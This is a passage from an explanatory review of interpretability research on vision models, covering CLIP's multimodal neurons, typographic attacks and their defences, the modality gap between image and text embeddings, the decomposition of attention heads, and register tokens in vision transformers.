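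*CoSy* (2024) offers a test that works for hidden units. An image generator produces pictures from the description. If the description is right, the unit should respond more strongly to them than to unrelated images. This can expose a wrong description but may miss one that is too narrow. If a unit responded to all vehicles, pictures of airplanes would activate it strongly, and "airplane" would seem correct. The IoU would penalize this label because the unit's mask would include many cars and buses. The test also depends on whether the generator's pictures match the description.

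According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), the unit being explained can be anything that produces one number for each input, so the same tests apply to neurons and to directions in a layer's activations.

### Removing labelled units

Morcos and colleagues (2018) cast doubt on the importance of easily named units. They found that removing units selective for one class from trained networks did not seem to reduce overall accuracy more than removing other units. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) ran further experiments and agreed, in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) examined what a single unit contributes and which of its properties predict that contribution.

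Overall accuracy can hide a large effect on a few classes. If removing a unit lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points in 4 of 365 classes and changed nothing else, the average would fall by only 0.2 points. Bau and colleagues (2020) therefore measured each class separately. They set units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer to zero and tested how well the network could tell a given scene from all others, a task where guessing is right half the time.

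For ski resorts, the four units that reduced accuracy the most when removed individually had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four reduced accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all 365 classes barely changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%. When the researchers kept only those 20 units and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. Results were similar for the other classes, with an average accuracy of 53.0% after removing the 20 most important units for a class.

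Bau and colleagues chose these units for their effect rather than their labels, so the experiment does not show that every labelled unit matters. But they found that units important to many classes tended to match a concept better than units important to one class or none. This is compatible with Morcos's result, because a snow unit that helps recognize several kinds of scene has a clear label without being selective for one class.

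Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN's descriptions to choose which units to remove. They trained a ResNet-18 on images from ten classes. Half of the images had the correct class name written in a corner. On test images with random names in the corner, the model's accuracy was 58.8%. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Removing 13 of these, starting with those that mattered least on ordinary images, raised accuracy by 4.9 points. Removing units in the same order without regard to their descriptions raised it by less than 1 point. The descriptions helped identify units that caused errors, although most of the damage from misleading text remained.

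The MICLIP study made a similar comparison across architectures. For each ImageNet class, Shi and colleagues selected the five hidden units that best matched its name, then doubled their activations or set them to zero. Doubling the activations raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by 5.3 points, and zeroing them lowered it by 17.2. Units that CLIP-Dissect selected had smaller effects, of 3.1 and 12.3 points. These results support the objection to relying on activation size, at least for that network.

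The transformer results are less favourable. In a ViT, zeroing MICLIP's five units lowered accuracy by only 0.04 points, while zeroing units chosen by activation size lowered it by 1.4. In CLIP's image encoder, the figures were 1.5 and 23.3. Doubling the activations of the units chosen by activation size also lowered CLIP's accuracy, by 8 points, so these units may matter for many classes rather than represent one concept. The units in both models were single coordinates of the residual stream, which are poor candidates for features. When the researchers applied MICLIP to directions from a sparse autoencoder instead, zeroing five of them lowered the ViT's accuracy by 32 points.

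## CLIP's multimodal neurons and the gap between its image and text embeddings

Most of the units described so far respond to something visible, such as a curve, a texture or an airplane. CLIP's image encoder also has units that respond to a person or an idea in whatever form it appears. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes one that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him, and images of the word "spider". Even with such units, CLIP does not give a photograph and its caption nearly the same embedding. Its image and text embeddings lie in separate regions of the space they share, a separation known as the modality gap.

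### How the units were found

Goh and colleagues studied four CLIP models, focusing on RN50-x4, whose image encoder is an enlarged ResNet-50. They made feature visualizations for units in the encoder's last convolutional layer and collected the dataset examples that activated each unit most. They also rendered English words as images and recorded which words activated each unit most.

A single visualization often mixed several things a unit responded to, so the team steered the optimization towards one theme at a time, such as faces or logos. They trained a linear probe on an earlier layer to distinguish images of the theme from others, and added the probe's score to the quantity they maximized. The score weighted each activation in that layer by its effect on the unit, so parts of the theme that barely affected the unit added little to the score.

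In a sample of 50 units, the team judged 76% interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64 to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic, and the team could not interpret the remaining 6%. Some polysemantic units responded to concepts with similar names, such as Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip in one unit.

The Spider-Man unit is number 244 in the penultimate layer. It responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to the written word "spider". The word was shown as an image, so only CLIP's image encoder processed it. The team compared the unit with a face detector in InceptionV1, which did not respond significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

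The team also examined an earlier version of CLIP that OpenAI had trained to generate text rather than match images with captions. Its features seemed similar, so the contrastive loss is probably not necessary for multimodal neurons to form.

### People, regions and emotions

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* catalogues more than a dozen families of units, including ones for religions, art styles, holidays and brands. It examines the person, region and emotion families in detail.

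CLIP represents most people it recognizes with a combination of units instead of a single dedicated unit. Donald Trump was the only person for whom the team found a unit in every model. They collected about 650 images that activated this unit to different degrees and labelled them without seeing the activations. Of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% were related to Trump. Photographs of Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated it less strongly. The team did not publish a similar count for the Spider-Man unit, so there is less evidence about its weaker activations.

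Region units respond to place names, buildings, clothing and faces, and many respond to the relevant part of an unlabelled world map. The team estimated that they make up about 4% of the layer. One unit for East Africa responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols. Its medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to depend mostly on people's ethnicity. Someone who looked only at the top images would miss this, because the medium activations came from a different kind of feature, unlike the curve unit's weaker activations, which came from imperfect curves. Other units linked the Middle East with terrorism and Latin America with immigration.

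English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion units. To find out how the units combine, Goh and colleagues approximated the score for an image and a text as

score ≈ xᵀWt / (|x| |t|)

Here x contains the activations of the image units, t is the text embedding, and W is a matrix of weights, so Wt assigns a weight to each image unit for a given text. The word "bored", for example, gave large weights to units for "relaxed" and "grumpy". The formula ignores where things are in the image, so the team tested it by increasing the activation of the most important unit for each emotion while CLIP processed a blank image. The score for the corresponding emotion word rose. The team removed units that responded to pairs of letters, so the published combinations are somewhat tidier than the model's.

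Units can also carry a lot of information about ordinary classes. A classifier that used an average of only three units per ImageNet class included the correct class in its top five guesses for 56.4% of images. However, OpenAI's summary of the work, *multimodal neurons*, reports that the team never found a unit for San Francisco, even though CLIP could often recognize photographs taken there. The team suspected that CLIP represented the city as a direction in its activations or in some more complex way.

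### Concept cells in the human brain

The word "multimodal" comes from a comparison with neuroscience. In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues recorded single brain cells in epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons, and reported that some cells responded to particular people. One cell fired for seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not for 80 pictures of other people, animals and places, according to *Perceptual and contextual awareness*. Another responded to photographs and sketches of Halle Berry and to her written name.

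These cells also respond to associated people. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* notes that the Aniston cell fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. This resembles the Trump unit's response to Mike Pence. However, many cells selective for a picture do not respond to the matching name. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 314 cells responded to exactly one picture, and only 86 of them also responded to the written name.

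Some human cells also respond to spoken names, which CLIP cannot process. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* explains that neuroscientists think the cells help to form memories of events, and that a person or object activates a group of them. CLIP's image encoder processes each image separately and stores nothing about it afterwards. The comparison therefore covers what activates the cells and units, not whether they have similar functions.

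### Written words that override objects

Because many units responded strongly to text, Goh and colleagues tested whether a written word could change how CLIP classified an object, which is called a typographic attack. They added eight copies of a word in fixed positions to each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing about 7 to 8% of the pixels. Without the words, a linear classifier trained on CLIP's activations identified 74.2% of the images correctly. An attack succeeded if the classifier's top choice changed to the class the team intended.

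The word "trash" changed CLIP's top choice to "waste container" in 95.4% of cases. "Shark" produced "great white shark" in 62.2%, "meow" produced "Siamese cat" in 46.5%, and three dollar signs produced "piggy bank" in 36.4%. The team chose the words by looking for units sensitive to text or by searching for effective class names, so these success rates are not typical. The piggy bank attack came from a unit that responded to piggy banks, "price", "cheap" and dollar signs.

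*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) reports a broader test, in which CLIP's average accuracy fell from 61.6% on the original images to 34.6% on images with misleading text added by computer. The proposed defence inserts a learned token before each class name and leaves the image encoder unchanged. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) later reported that this defence raised one CLIP model's accuracy on real photographs with misleading text from 54.4% to 62.2%. Only the text embeddings changed, so the image embeddings must still have contained information about some of the objects that CLIP had misclassified.

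### Tracing the errors to attention heads

Hufe and colleagues studied CLIP models whose image encoder is a ViT instead of a convolutional network. They wrote a wrong class name at a random place on each photograph and trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to predict the object and the other to predict the written word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the network. Accuracy for the word stayed low in the early layers, then rose sharply in the second half and exceeded 99% by the last layer.

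The attention layers added most of this information, so the researchers looked for the heads responsible. They placed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention from the class token to the image patches went to those containing text. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, had an unusually high share. One of them also attended more to the image patches in some ordinary ImageNet photographs, many of which contained watermarks or copyright tags.

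The researchers then removed heads one by one, starting with the highest scores. Each removal set the head's contribution to the class token to zero but left the patch tokens unchanged. They kept a removal only if it improved accuracy on images with misleading text, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by one percentage point. In the model that gained most on the synthetic ImageNet test, accuracy on images with misleading text rose from 46.7% to 68.8%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.7 points. No model lost more than about 10% of its heads.

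Hufe and colleagues tested the causal role of these heads more directly by changing how the heads divided their attention. Moving attention from the image patches to the class token reduced the written word's influence on the prediction, and moving it the other way increased that influence. This is strong evidence that the heads transfer information about text to the class token, although errors remained after the heads were removed.

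A head can attend to text without transferring anything useful from it, so Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, also considered the content. They chose random directions in each head's output. For each direction, they calculated how much more attention to a patch would increase the output:

attribution = A(V − F)

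A is the attention the patch receives, V is how strongly the chosen direction appears in what the head takes from that patch, and F is the attention-weighted average of V over all patches. Suppose a text patch and a background patch each receive an attention of 0.5, and V is 2 for the text and 0 for the background. F is then 1, and the attributions are 0.5 and −0.5. The method ignores negative values, so all the attribution for this direction goes to the text. The head's score is the average over many directions.

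In one large CLIP model, redirecting the class token's attention to itself in 15 heads raised accuracy on real images with misleading text from about 53% to 76%. The model chose the written word about 15% of the time, down from 42%. Editing only the four highest-scoring heads raised accuracy to 66.5%, so the information about the text does not pass through just one or two heads. Accuracy on ordinary images again fell by less than one percentage point.

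The edits helped much less in vision-language models, where the language model receives the patch tokens, with or without the class token. Hufe and colleagues had warned that information about text could still reach the language model through the patch tokens. Liu, Ye and colleagues therefore set the entire output of the selected heads to zero in seven of these models. Accuracy on questions about images with misleading text rose by 0.01 to 1.73 percentage points. The heads that cause many of CLIP's errors seem to explain only a small part of the errors in these models, at least when researchers select them this way.

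### Measuring the modality gap

The misleading words in these experiments were all inside images. The modality gap is a difference between the outputs of the two encoders, one of which receives images and the other ordinary text. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, measured it on 5,000 photographs with captions from COCO, a standard image collection. Let xᵢ be the embedding of photograph i and yᵢ that of its caption, both scaled to length 1. The gap is

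Δ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ − (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ

The gap, Δ, is the mean image embedding minus the mean text embedding. For CLIP, its length was 0.82. The maximum is 2, which would require all the images to share one embedding and all the texts to share the opposite one. Liang and colleagues found similar gaps in models for video, medical images and protein sequences.

The difference between the mean image and text embeddings, Δ, can be zero even when the two kinds of embedding are separated. For example, if two images have the embeddings (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and two texts have (0, 1) and (0, −1), both means are (0, 0), but no image lies near a text. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) defines the gap more broadly, as the tendency of the two kinds of embedding to occupy distinct regions instead of mixing fully.

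### Why training can leave a gap in place

Researchers usually write the learned factor eᵗ in CLIP's loss as 1/τ, where τ is the temperature. The factor rose from about 14 to 100 during training, so τ fell from about 0.07 to 0.01.

Suppose the similarity between a photograph and its own caption is 0.30, and the similarity with a wrong caption is 0.20. At a temperature of 0.01, the odds in favour of the right caption are

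exp(0.30/0.01) / exp(0.20/0.01) = exp(10) ≈ 22,000

If the similarities were 0.80 and 0.70, the odds would be the same. The loss therefore does not require matching embeddings to be close together, as long as wrong pairs are slightly further apart. Even a small difference is enough because the temperature is low. At a temperature of 1, a difference of 0.10 would give odds of only 1.1 to 1.

Liang and colleagues tested whether CLIP's loss favours a gap between image and text embeddings by moving the two sets towards each other and rescaling the embeddings to length 1. At CLIP's final temperature, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82 and rose as the gap closed. At higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss. The gap shrank substantially or disappeared when they trained CLIP further at temperatures of 0.1 and 1, but not when they used low temperatures.

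### Rival explanations for its origin

Liang and colleagues attributed the gap partly to initialization, the random weights a network has before training. An untrained network tends to map all its inputs into a narrow cone, a small range of directions. A ReLU can contribute by bringing vectors closer in direction. The vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1) point in opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −1, but a ReLU turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a similarity of 0. Over many layers, vectors can become almost parallel. In an untrained ResNet, the average cosine similarity between two embeddings was 0.99.

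Different random weights produced different cones, even when the networks had the same architecture and received the same data. CLIP's two encoders would therefore have a gap before training even if both received images. To test how much of this gap remains after training, Liang and colleagues trained one model from an ordinary initialization and another whose text embeddings they had first rotated to match the image embeddings. During training, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 in the first model and from 0.04 to 0.75 in the second. Initialization evidently affects the final gap, but training can create a large gap on its own. Each training batch had 64 pairs, far fewer than CLIP's 32,768, so the experiment does not establish how much initialization contributes to CLIP's gap.

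Another explanation is that the contrastive loss causes the gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes an idealized experiment that removed the other proposed causes, and a gap was still present at the end of training. The paper proposes the name "contrastive gap" because, on this account, the gap can arise without different types of data.

Mismatched image-text pairs may also contribute to the gap. Liang and colleagues simulated six pairs on a sphere, with two mismatched so that each of those two images was closer to the other's text than to its own. At a low temperature, the loss was lower with a gap between images and texts, but this was no longer true once they corrected the mismatches. This is probably because the loss at low temperature is large when a wrong pair is more similar than the right one, and moving the images and texts apart can reduce that difference in similarity.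 Real captions often fit several photographs, but the simulation does not show how large this effect is in CLIP.

A third explanation is that captions contain less information than images. "A dog on a beach" leaves out the dog's breed, the weather and most of the background, so a text embedding cannot contain everything that an image embedding can. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) attributes this view to Schrodi and colleagues. *UOT-Gap* (2026) supports part of it with a mathematical result. The paper measures how much change is needed to transform one set of embeddings into the other, with a penalty for adding or removing content. If one set contains content that the other lacks, this measure cannot be zero. The result applies only to that measure and does not prove that missing content causes the difference between the means.

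*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) disputes the explanation using a case in which two images share one caption. It argues that the loss is lowest when all three embeddings coincide. But by its own formula, the loss is the same at any distance, as long as both images are equally far from the caption. The example therefore shows that missing information doesn't have to force a gap, but not that training would close one.

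The explanations are compatible. The evidence is strongest for the combined effect of initialization and the loss, because Liang and colleagues directly changed the starting gap and the temperature. *Decipher the Modality Gap* points out that most studies tested their hypotheses on only a few pairs.

### Whether closing the gap helps

The size of the gap makes little difference to ordinary classification, because changing an image's similarity to every class name by the same amount leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged. Liang and colleagues tried different gaps on five tasks and reported the best accuracy for each. A smaller gap raised accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, from 54.1% to 56.5%, and a larger gap raised it on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, from 90.1% to 90.8%. Accuracy on the other three tasks rose by less than one percentage point. Some of these improvements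 may come from picking the best of several gaps.

Liang and colleagues also reduced one kind of bias by increasing the gap from 0.82 to 0.97. CLIP then assigned offensive labels, such as "criminal", to fewer photographs of people from every racial group in the test. For white people, the proportion fell from 15.7% to 13.7%. Gaps that were too small or too large made different biases worse, so the size of the gap is not a simple measure of quality.

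The gap matters more when someone searches images and texts together. Liang and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.51 between two captions. If a search phrase has a similarity of 0.30 with the right photograph, an unrelated caption could easily rank above it. Closing the gap could correct this, but *Decipher the Modality Gap* notes that two methods for narrowing it after training sometimes reduced performance on other tasks.

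Changing the training may be a better approach. *CAFe* (2025) trained a vision-language model with both a contrastive loss and text generation, and reported that this removed the gap from the model's embeddings. The training also changed other properties of the model, so any improvement in performance may not come from the smaller gap. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the gap does not have the same effect or the same remedy in every task.

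### Shared features in separate regions

The Spider-Man unit is consistent with the modality gap, partly because they concern different comparisons. The unit is in the image encoder and responds to photographs, drawings and images of words. The gap is between the final outputs of the image and text encoders.

A gap can exist between image and text embeddings even when both encoders share features. Suppose embeddings have three coordinates. The first is 0.6 for every image and −0.6 for every text. The second is 0.8 for spiders and 0 for dogs, and the third is 0 for spiders and 0.8 for dogs. A photograph of a spider is then (0.6, 0.8, 0), the caption "spider" is (−0.6, 0.8, 0), and the caption "dog" is (−0.6, 0, 0.8). The photograph's similarity is 0.28 with the right caption and −0.36 with the wrong one, so CLIP would choose correctly. Yet its similarity with a photograph of a dog is 0.36,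 higher than with its own caption. With equal numbers of spiders and dogs, the gap between the mean image and text embeddings is 1.2.

Real components may not divide neatly into shared and separate ones. *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (2025) measures how differently each component responds to images and text, and treats specialization in one of them as potentially useful rather than as a defect. In the simplified example, an image of the word "spider" could have the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0), the same as the photograph's. The written word would activate the spider feature, but the embedding would still lie among the image embeddings because it came from the image encoder.

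## Attention heads and tokens in vision transformers

In a vision transformer, only attention moves information from one part of an image to another. Some heads in CLIP pass written words to the class token, which causes many of CLIP's errors on images with misleading text. By splitting CLIP's image embedding into the parts that come from each head and each patch, researchers found other heads that contribute mainly information about colour, number or place. The patch results are easiest to interpret if each token describes its own patch, but in many large ViTs a few background tokens lose much of that information and hold information about the whole image instead.

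### How early a ViT combines distant parts of an image

A convolutional layer combines only nearby positions. If its map has 14 by 14 positions and every grid of weights is three by three, information moves at most one position per layer and needs 13 layers to get from one corner to the opposite one. Real convolutional networks need fewer layers because they shrink their maps along the way. A ViT with 14 by 14 patches can move information between opposite corners in the first layer, since every token can attend to every other token.

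In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues compared trained ViTs with trained convolutional networks and found that attention lets ViTs gather information from the whole image in early layers. A ViT need not learn to do this, since attention layers can also behave like convolutions (*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, 2021). The ViTs' representations also changed less from layer to layer than those of the convolutional networks, partly because residual connections carry features strongly from lower layers to higher ones.

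The individual features in early layers are nevertheless mostly local. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports hand labels for about 6,600 features, 200 from each layer of three ViTs. One first-layer feature detected L-shaped corners but did not respond when a patch border cut through the corner. A convolutional network's filters slide over the image in small steps, so they have no such fixed borders. These local features are compatible with Raghu's result, because a token can receive information from the whole image while most of its features still describe its own patch.

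Later layers had more features for objects and their parts, including one for the foreheads of various animals. This progression resembles the one in InceptionV1. The second layer of one ViT had a family of curve detectors that together covered all angles. Other features responded to a particular row, column or patch, regardless of what the image showed there. In deeper layers, these position features covered larger and vaguer areas, probably because attention had mixed information between tokens.

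### CLIP's image embedding as a sum

Each layer of a ViT adds its output to the residual stream, so the final class token is a sum with terms from every layer. CLIP multiplies this token by a matrix P to produce the image embedding. Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so the embedding is also a sum with separate terms for each layer.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, divided the attention terms further, by head and by token. The contribution of token i through head h of layer l is

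c(i, l, h) = α(i, l, h) · P W(l, h) z(i)

Here z(i) is the token's vector before the layer, α is the attention weight from the class token to that token, and W is the matrix the head applies to the vector. Summing c over all tokens gives one head's contribution, while summing it over all heads and layers gives one token's contribution. Each sum is a vector in CLIP's shared image-text embedding space, so researchers can compare it with the embedding of a phrase.

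For example, suppose embeddings have two coordinates, and the text embeddings are (1, 0) for "red" and (0, 1) for "beach". For a photograph of a red ball on a beach, head A contributes (3, 1), head B contributes (0, 2), head C contributes (1, 0), and the rest of the model contributes nothing. The image embedding is the sum, (4, 3), which has length 5. Its cosine similarity with "red" is 4/5 = 0.8, of which 0.6 comes from head A and 0.2 from head C. Its similarity with "beach" is 3/5 = 0.6, of which 0.2 comes from head A and 0.4 from head B.

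A normalization step before P rescales the class token by an amount that depends on all the terms in the sum. Gandelsman and colleagues recorded this amount for each image and treated it as a constant. The split is therefore exact for a given image, but changing one term would slightly change the scale of the others.

### Which layers contribute directly

To find out which terms matter, the researchers replaced them with their average over the ImageNet validation images and measured how well CLIP still classified those images. Replacing the terms of all the MLPs at once lowered accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1% in ViT-L, a model with 24 layers. Replacing the terms of every attention layer except the last four also made little difference. Accuracy fell drastically when they replaced the terms of the last four as well.

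The early layers and the MLPs are still useful. The experiment changed only what each layer adds directly to the final embedding, and the later layers received the earlier layers' original outputs. An early layer that detects edges could be essential to every later head and have almost no direct effect.

### Choosing phrases for a head

Gandelsman and colleagues described the heads in the last four layers with an algorithm called TextSpan. For each head, it uses the head's contributions to many images and a large pool of phrases with their text embeddings. It works as follows:

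1. For every phrase, calculate the dot product of its embedding with the head's contribution to each image.
2. Choose the phrase whose dot products vary most from image to image.
3. Remove the direction of that phrase from the head's contributions and from the embeddings of the other phrases.
4. Repeat these steps until there are enough phrases.

The algorithm looks for variation because a head that adds the same vector to every image does nothing to distinguish them.

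To continue the invented example, suppose head A contributes (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) to four photographs. The dot products with "red" are 3, 3, −3 and −3, which have a variance of 9. For "beach" the variance is 1. A third phrase, "sunset", has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and a variance of 6.12. TextSpan chooses "red" first and removes the first coordinate from all the contributions and embeddings. This leaves "sunset" with the embedding (0, 0.6) and a variance of 0.36, so TextSpan chooses "beach" second. Most of the score for "sunset" came from its overlap with "red", and the third step prevents the algorithm from counting that overlap twice.

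### Heads for colour, number and place

The last four layers of ViT-L have 64 heads. The researchers labelled one head "colors"; the first phrases in its list included "A charcoal gray color" and "Sepia-toned photograph". The list for the "counting" head included "Image with six subjects" and "An image of the number 10", and the list for the "geo-locations" head consisted of descriptions of photographs taken in places such as Arizona, Alberta and Rio de Janeiro. The researchers also found heads for shapes, textures and letters of the alphabet.

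Some labels fit only some of a head's phrases. The counting head's phrases include both groups of people and written numerals, which may be two different things. Other heads have no obvious theme; the first five phrases for one concerned dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and castle walls. Gandelsman and colleagues suggested that such a head may have no single role, that the pool of phrases may lack the right one, or that several heads may share a role.

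The pool of phrases also affects how uniform the lists look. ChatGPT wrote the pool's 3,498 phrases. After seeing the first results, the researchers asked it for more phrases of the kinds they had noticed, such as colours and letters. This made a head that varies with colour more likely to get a list of only colours.

To test the phrases as a set, the researchers kept only the part of each head's contribution that lay along its 60 phrases and replaced everything else in the embedding with averages. Accuracy was 72.8%, close to the original 75.3%. This is weaker evidence for the phrases than it seems, because each head in ViT-L works with vectors of 64 numbers, so its output can vary in at most 64 independent directions. Almost any 60 phrases would capture much of that variation. The ChatGPT phrases also preserved more accuracy than common English words or random directions at every size tested,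 from 10 phrases to 60, which is better evidence. This supports the full set of phrases, but not the one-word label that a person gives a head after reading the first few.

### Removing backgrounds and outlining objects

A head's label should predict the effect of removing the head. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. CLIP tends to misclassify a water bird on a land background. They replaced the direct contribution of each head they had labelled as location-related with its average. In ViT-L, this raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%.

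Removing ten random heads also raised accuracy, to 57.7% in the best of five attempts, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to location. The gap between chosen and random heads was smaller in a smaller model, where removing the chosen heads gave 57.5% and removing the best random set gave 52.3%. In the largest model, removing the chosen heads raised accuracy only from 37.2% to 43.3%, but removing random heads did not help.

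The other test used the contributions of patches to outline objects, which the model had not been trained to do. For an image of a dog, the researchers calculated the dot product of each patch's total contribution with the embedding of "An image of a dog". They subtracted the average result for all ImageNet classes and counted every patch above a threshold as part of the dog. On 4,276 images with hand-drawn outlines, this method classified 75.2% of pixels correctly as object or background, compared with 70.3% for the best of six other heat-map methods.

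These maps show which tokens contribute to the embedding, but not exactly which pixels do, because by the last four layers a token may contain information that attention moved from elsewhere in the image.

### Neurons that act through later heads

The MLPs' small direct effect left open what their neurons do. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, followed one indirect route, from a neuron through the later attention heads to the embedding. A neuron adds a fixed vector w to each token, multiplied by its activation p(i) on that token. Later heads carry some of this to the class token. The neuron's total effect by this route is

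φ = Σ p(i) · a(i, l′, h) · P W(l′, h) w

where the sum covers all tokens i and all heads h in later layers l′, and a is the attention from the class token. Only p and a depend on the image. The rest is a fixed vector for each later head.

In a 12-layer CLIP model, these effects were largest in the ninth to eleventh layers. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. Replacing a neuron's effect with a single direction, multiplied by a different number for each image, caused almost no loss of accuracy.

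The researchers also ran the more usual experiment, replacing each neuron's activation with its average. Doing this to a whole layer of neurons left accuracy at 52.3%, while removing only the same neurons' effects through later heads left it at 29.6%. They attributed the difference to self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for missing ones. The lower figure therefore reflects what these neurons normally contribute, but overstates how much the model depends on them.

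Since each neuron's effect lies roughly along one direction, the researchers could approximate that direction with a weighted sum of text embeddings. The words for a single neuron often had little in common. For one neuron they included "yacht" and "cabriolet", and the images it affected most showed boats and cars.

This suggested a way to predict CLIP's mistakes. To make pictures of dogs that CLIP would classify as deer, the researchers found the neurons that matter most for telling the two apart and collected other words associated with those neurons. A language model wrote scenes that combined these words with a dog, and an image generator drew them. On average, 22.7 of 100 pictures fooled CLIP, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons. For ships that CLIP would take for trucks, the figures were 5.7 and 0. The words evidently say something true about the neurons, although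 CLIP classified most of the pictures correctly. One reason may be that the method ignores how neurons affect each other and how they change where later heads attend. *(Gandelsman and colleagues left both to future work.)*

### Encoders without a text encoder

Most ViTs have no text encoder, so their embeddings cannot be compared directly with phrases. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) trained a linear map for each head and MLP to convert its contribution into CLIP's space. Training pushes the combined converted contributions to point in the same direction as CLIP's embedding of the same image. It also keeps each map close to a rotation, so that features that are strong in a component stay strong after conversion.

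One of the models, DeiT, is an ImageNet classifier, so its output layer has a direction for every class. The researchers used these directions to find the ten classes that best described each component, then repeated the search after converting everything to CLIP's space. On average, only 18.5% of the classes matched exactly, though some of the others were similar. When all components shared one map to CLIP's space, only 8% matched. Phrases for these models are therefore less reliable than phrases for CLIP itself.

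Direct effects are concentrated in the last few layers only in some models. When Balasubramanian and colleagues replaced the contributions of the last few layers with averages, CLIP and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, lost all their accuracy. Models trained on ImageNet declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers were replaced. In these models, many components represent the same property, and one component often represents several. The researchers therefore scored every component for every property instead of giving each a single label. Removing the ten components most specific to location improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in all six models tested. In DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, it rose from 80.0% to 91.1%.

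### Background tokens with unusually large values

DINO's attention maps often outline the main object in an image, but DINOv2's have bright spots in seemingly empty areas. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab et al., 2023) traced these spots to tokens whose vectors have a very high norm (length). In the largest DINOv2 model, most norms were below 100, but about 2% of tokens had norms above 150. These outliers appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest model sizes. CLIP models and ImageNet classifiers had them too.

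The outliers tended to occur on patches that looked very similar to their neighbours, such as plain background. Linear probes showed that the outliers had lost information about their own patch. A probe could identify a normal token's position 41.7% of the time but an outlier's only 22.8%, and it reconstructed the patch's pixels less accurately from an outlier. But a probe that identified the type of aircraft in a photograph from one token was right 79.1% of the time with an outlier and 17.1% with a normal token. On ImageNet the difference was much smaller, at 69.0% and 65.8%.

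Darcet and colleagues proposed that large ViTs learn to recognize redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. If so, a ViT with spare tokens should not need to do this. They trained new models with a few extra tokens, called registers, which have learned starting values and are discarded at the end. The outliers disappeared from the patches in all three kinds of model, and one register was enough to remove the visible spots.

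Adding registers hardly changed accuracy on ImageNet, but it sometimes considerably improved performance on tasks that depend on individual patches. On one dataset, the success rate of a method that locates objects from a model's features without labels rose from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2 but fell from 38.8% to 37.1% for a CLIP model. Registers have since become standard in some designs, and *ViT-5* (2026) uses four in every model.

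### The neurons that create the outliers

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that a few neurons determine where the outliers appear. In one CLIP model, outliers first appeared after the MLP in layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons had consistently high activations on them. To test whether these neurons were the cause, the researchers copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. This moved the outlier to that patch, and the researchers could use the method to arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. Changing random neurons had little effect.

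The researchers used the same edit to move the outliers out of the image and into one extra token, initially all zeros, which they added to models trained without registers. In DINOv2, this raised the success rate for locating objects from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a model trained with registers. In CLIP, the edit again made almost no difference.

Setting the neurons to zero everywhere lowered the CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%. Moving their activations to an extra token, which also leaves the neurons at zero on every patch, did not change accuracy. The model therefore needs an outlier somewhere, but it does not have to be on a particular patch.

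It is less clear whether the model needs the information in the outlier. Jiang and colleagues found that a bias added to the attention layers could replace the token. The model may partly need a place to direct attention when a head has nothing useful to collect. The probes do not settle this, and Parodi, Matelsky and Segado found that zeroing registers overstates how much the model needs their content.

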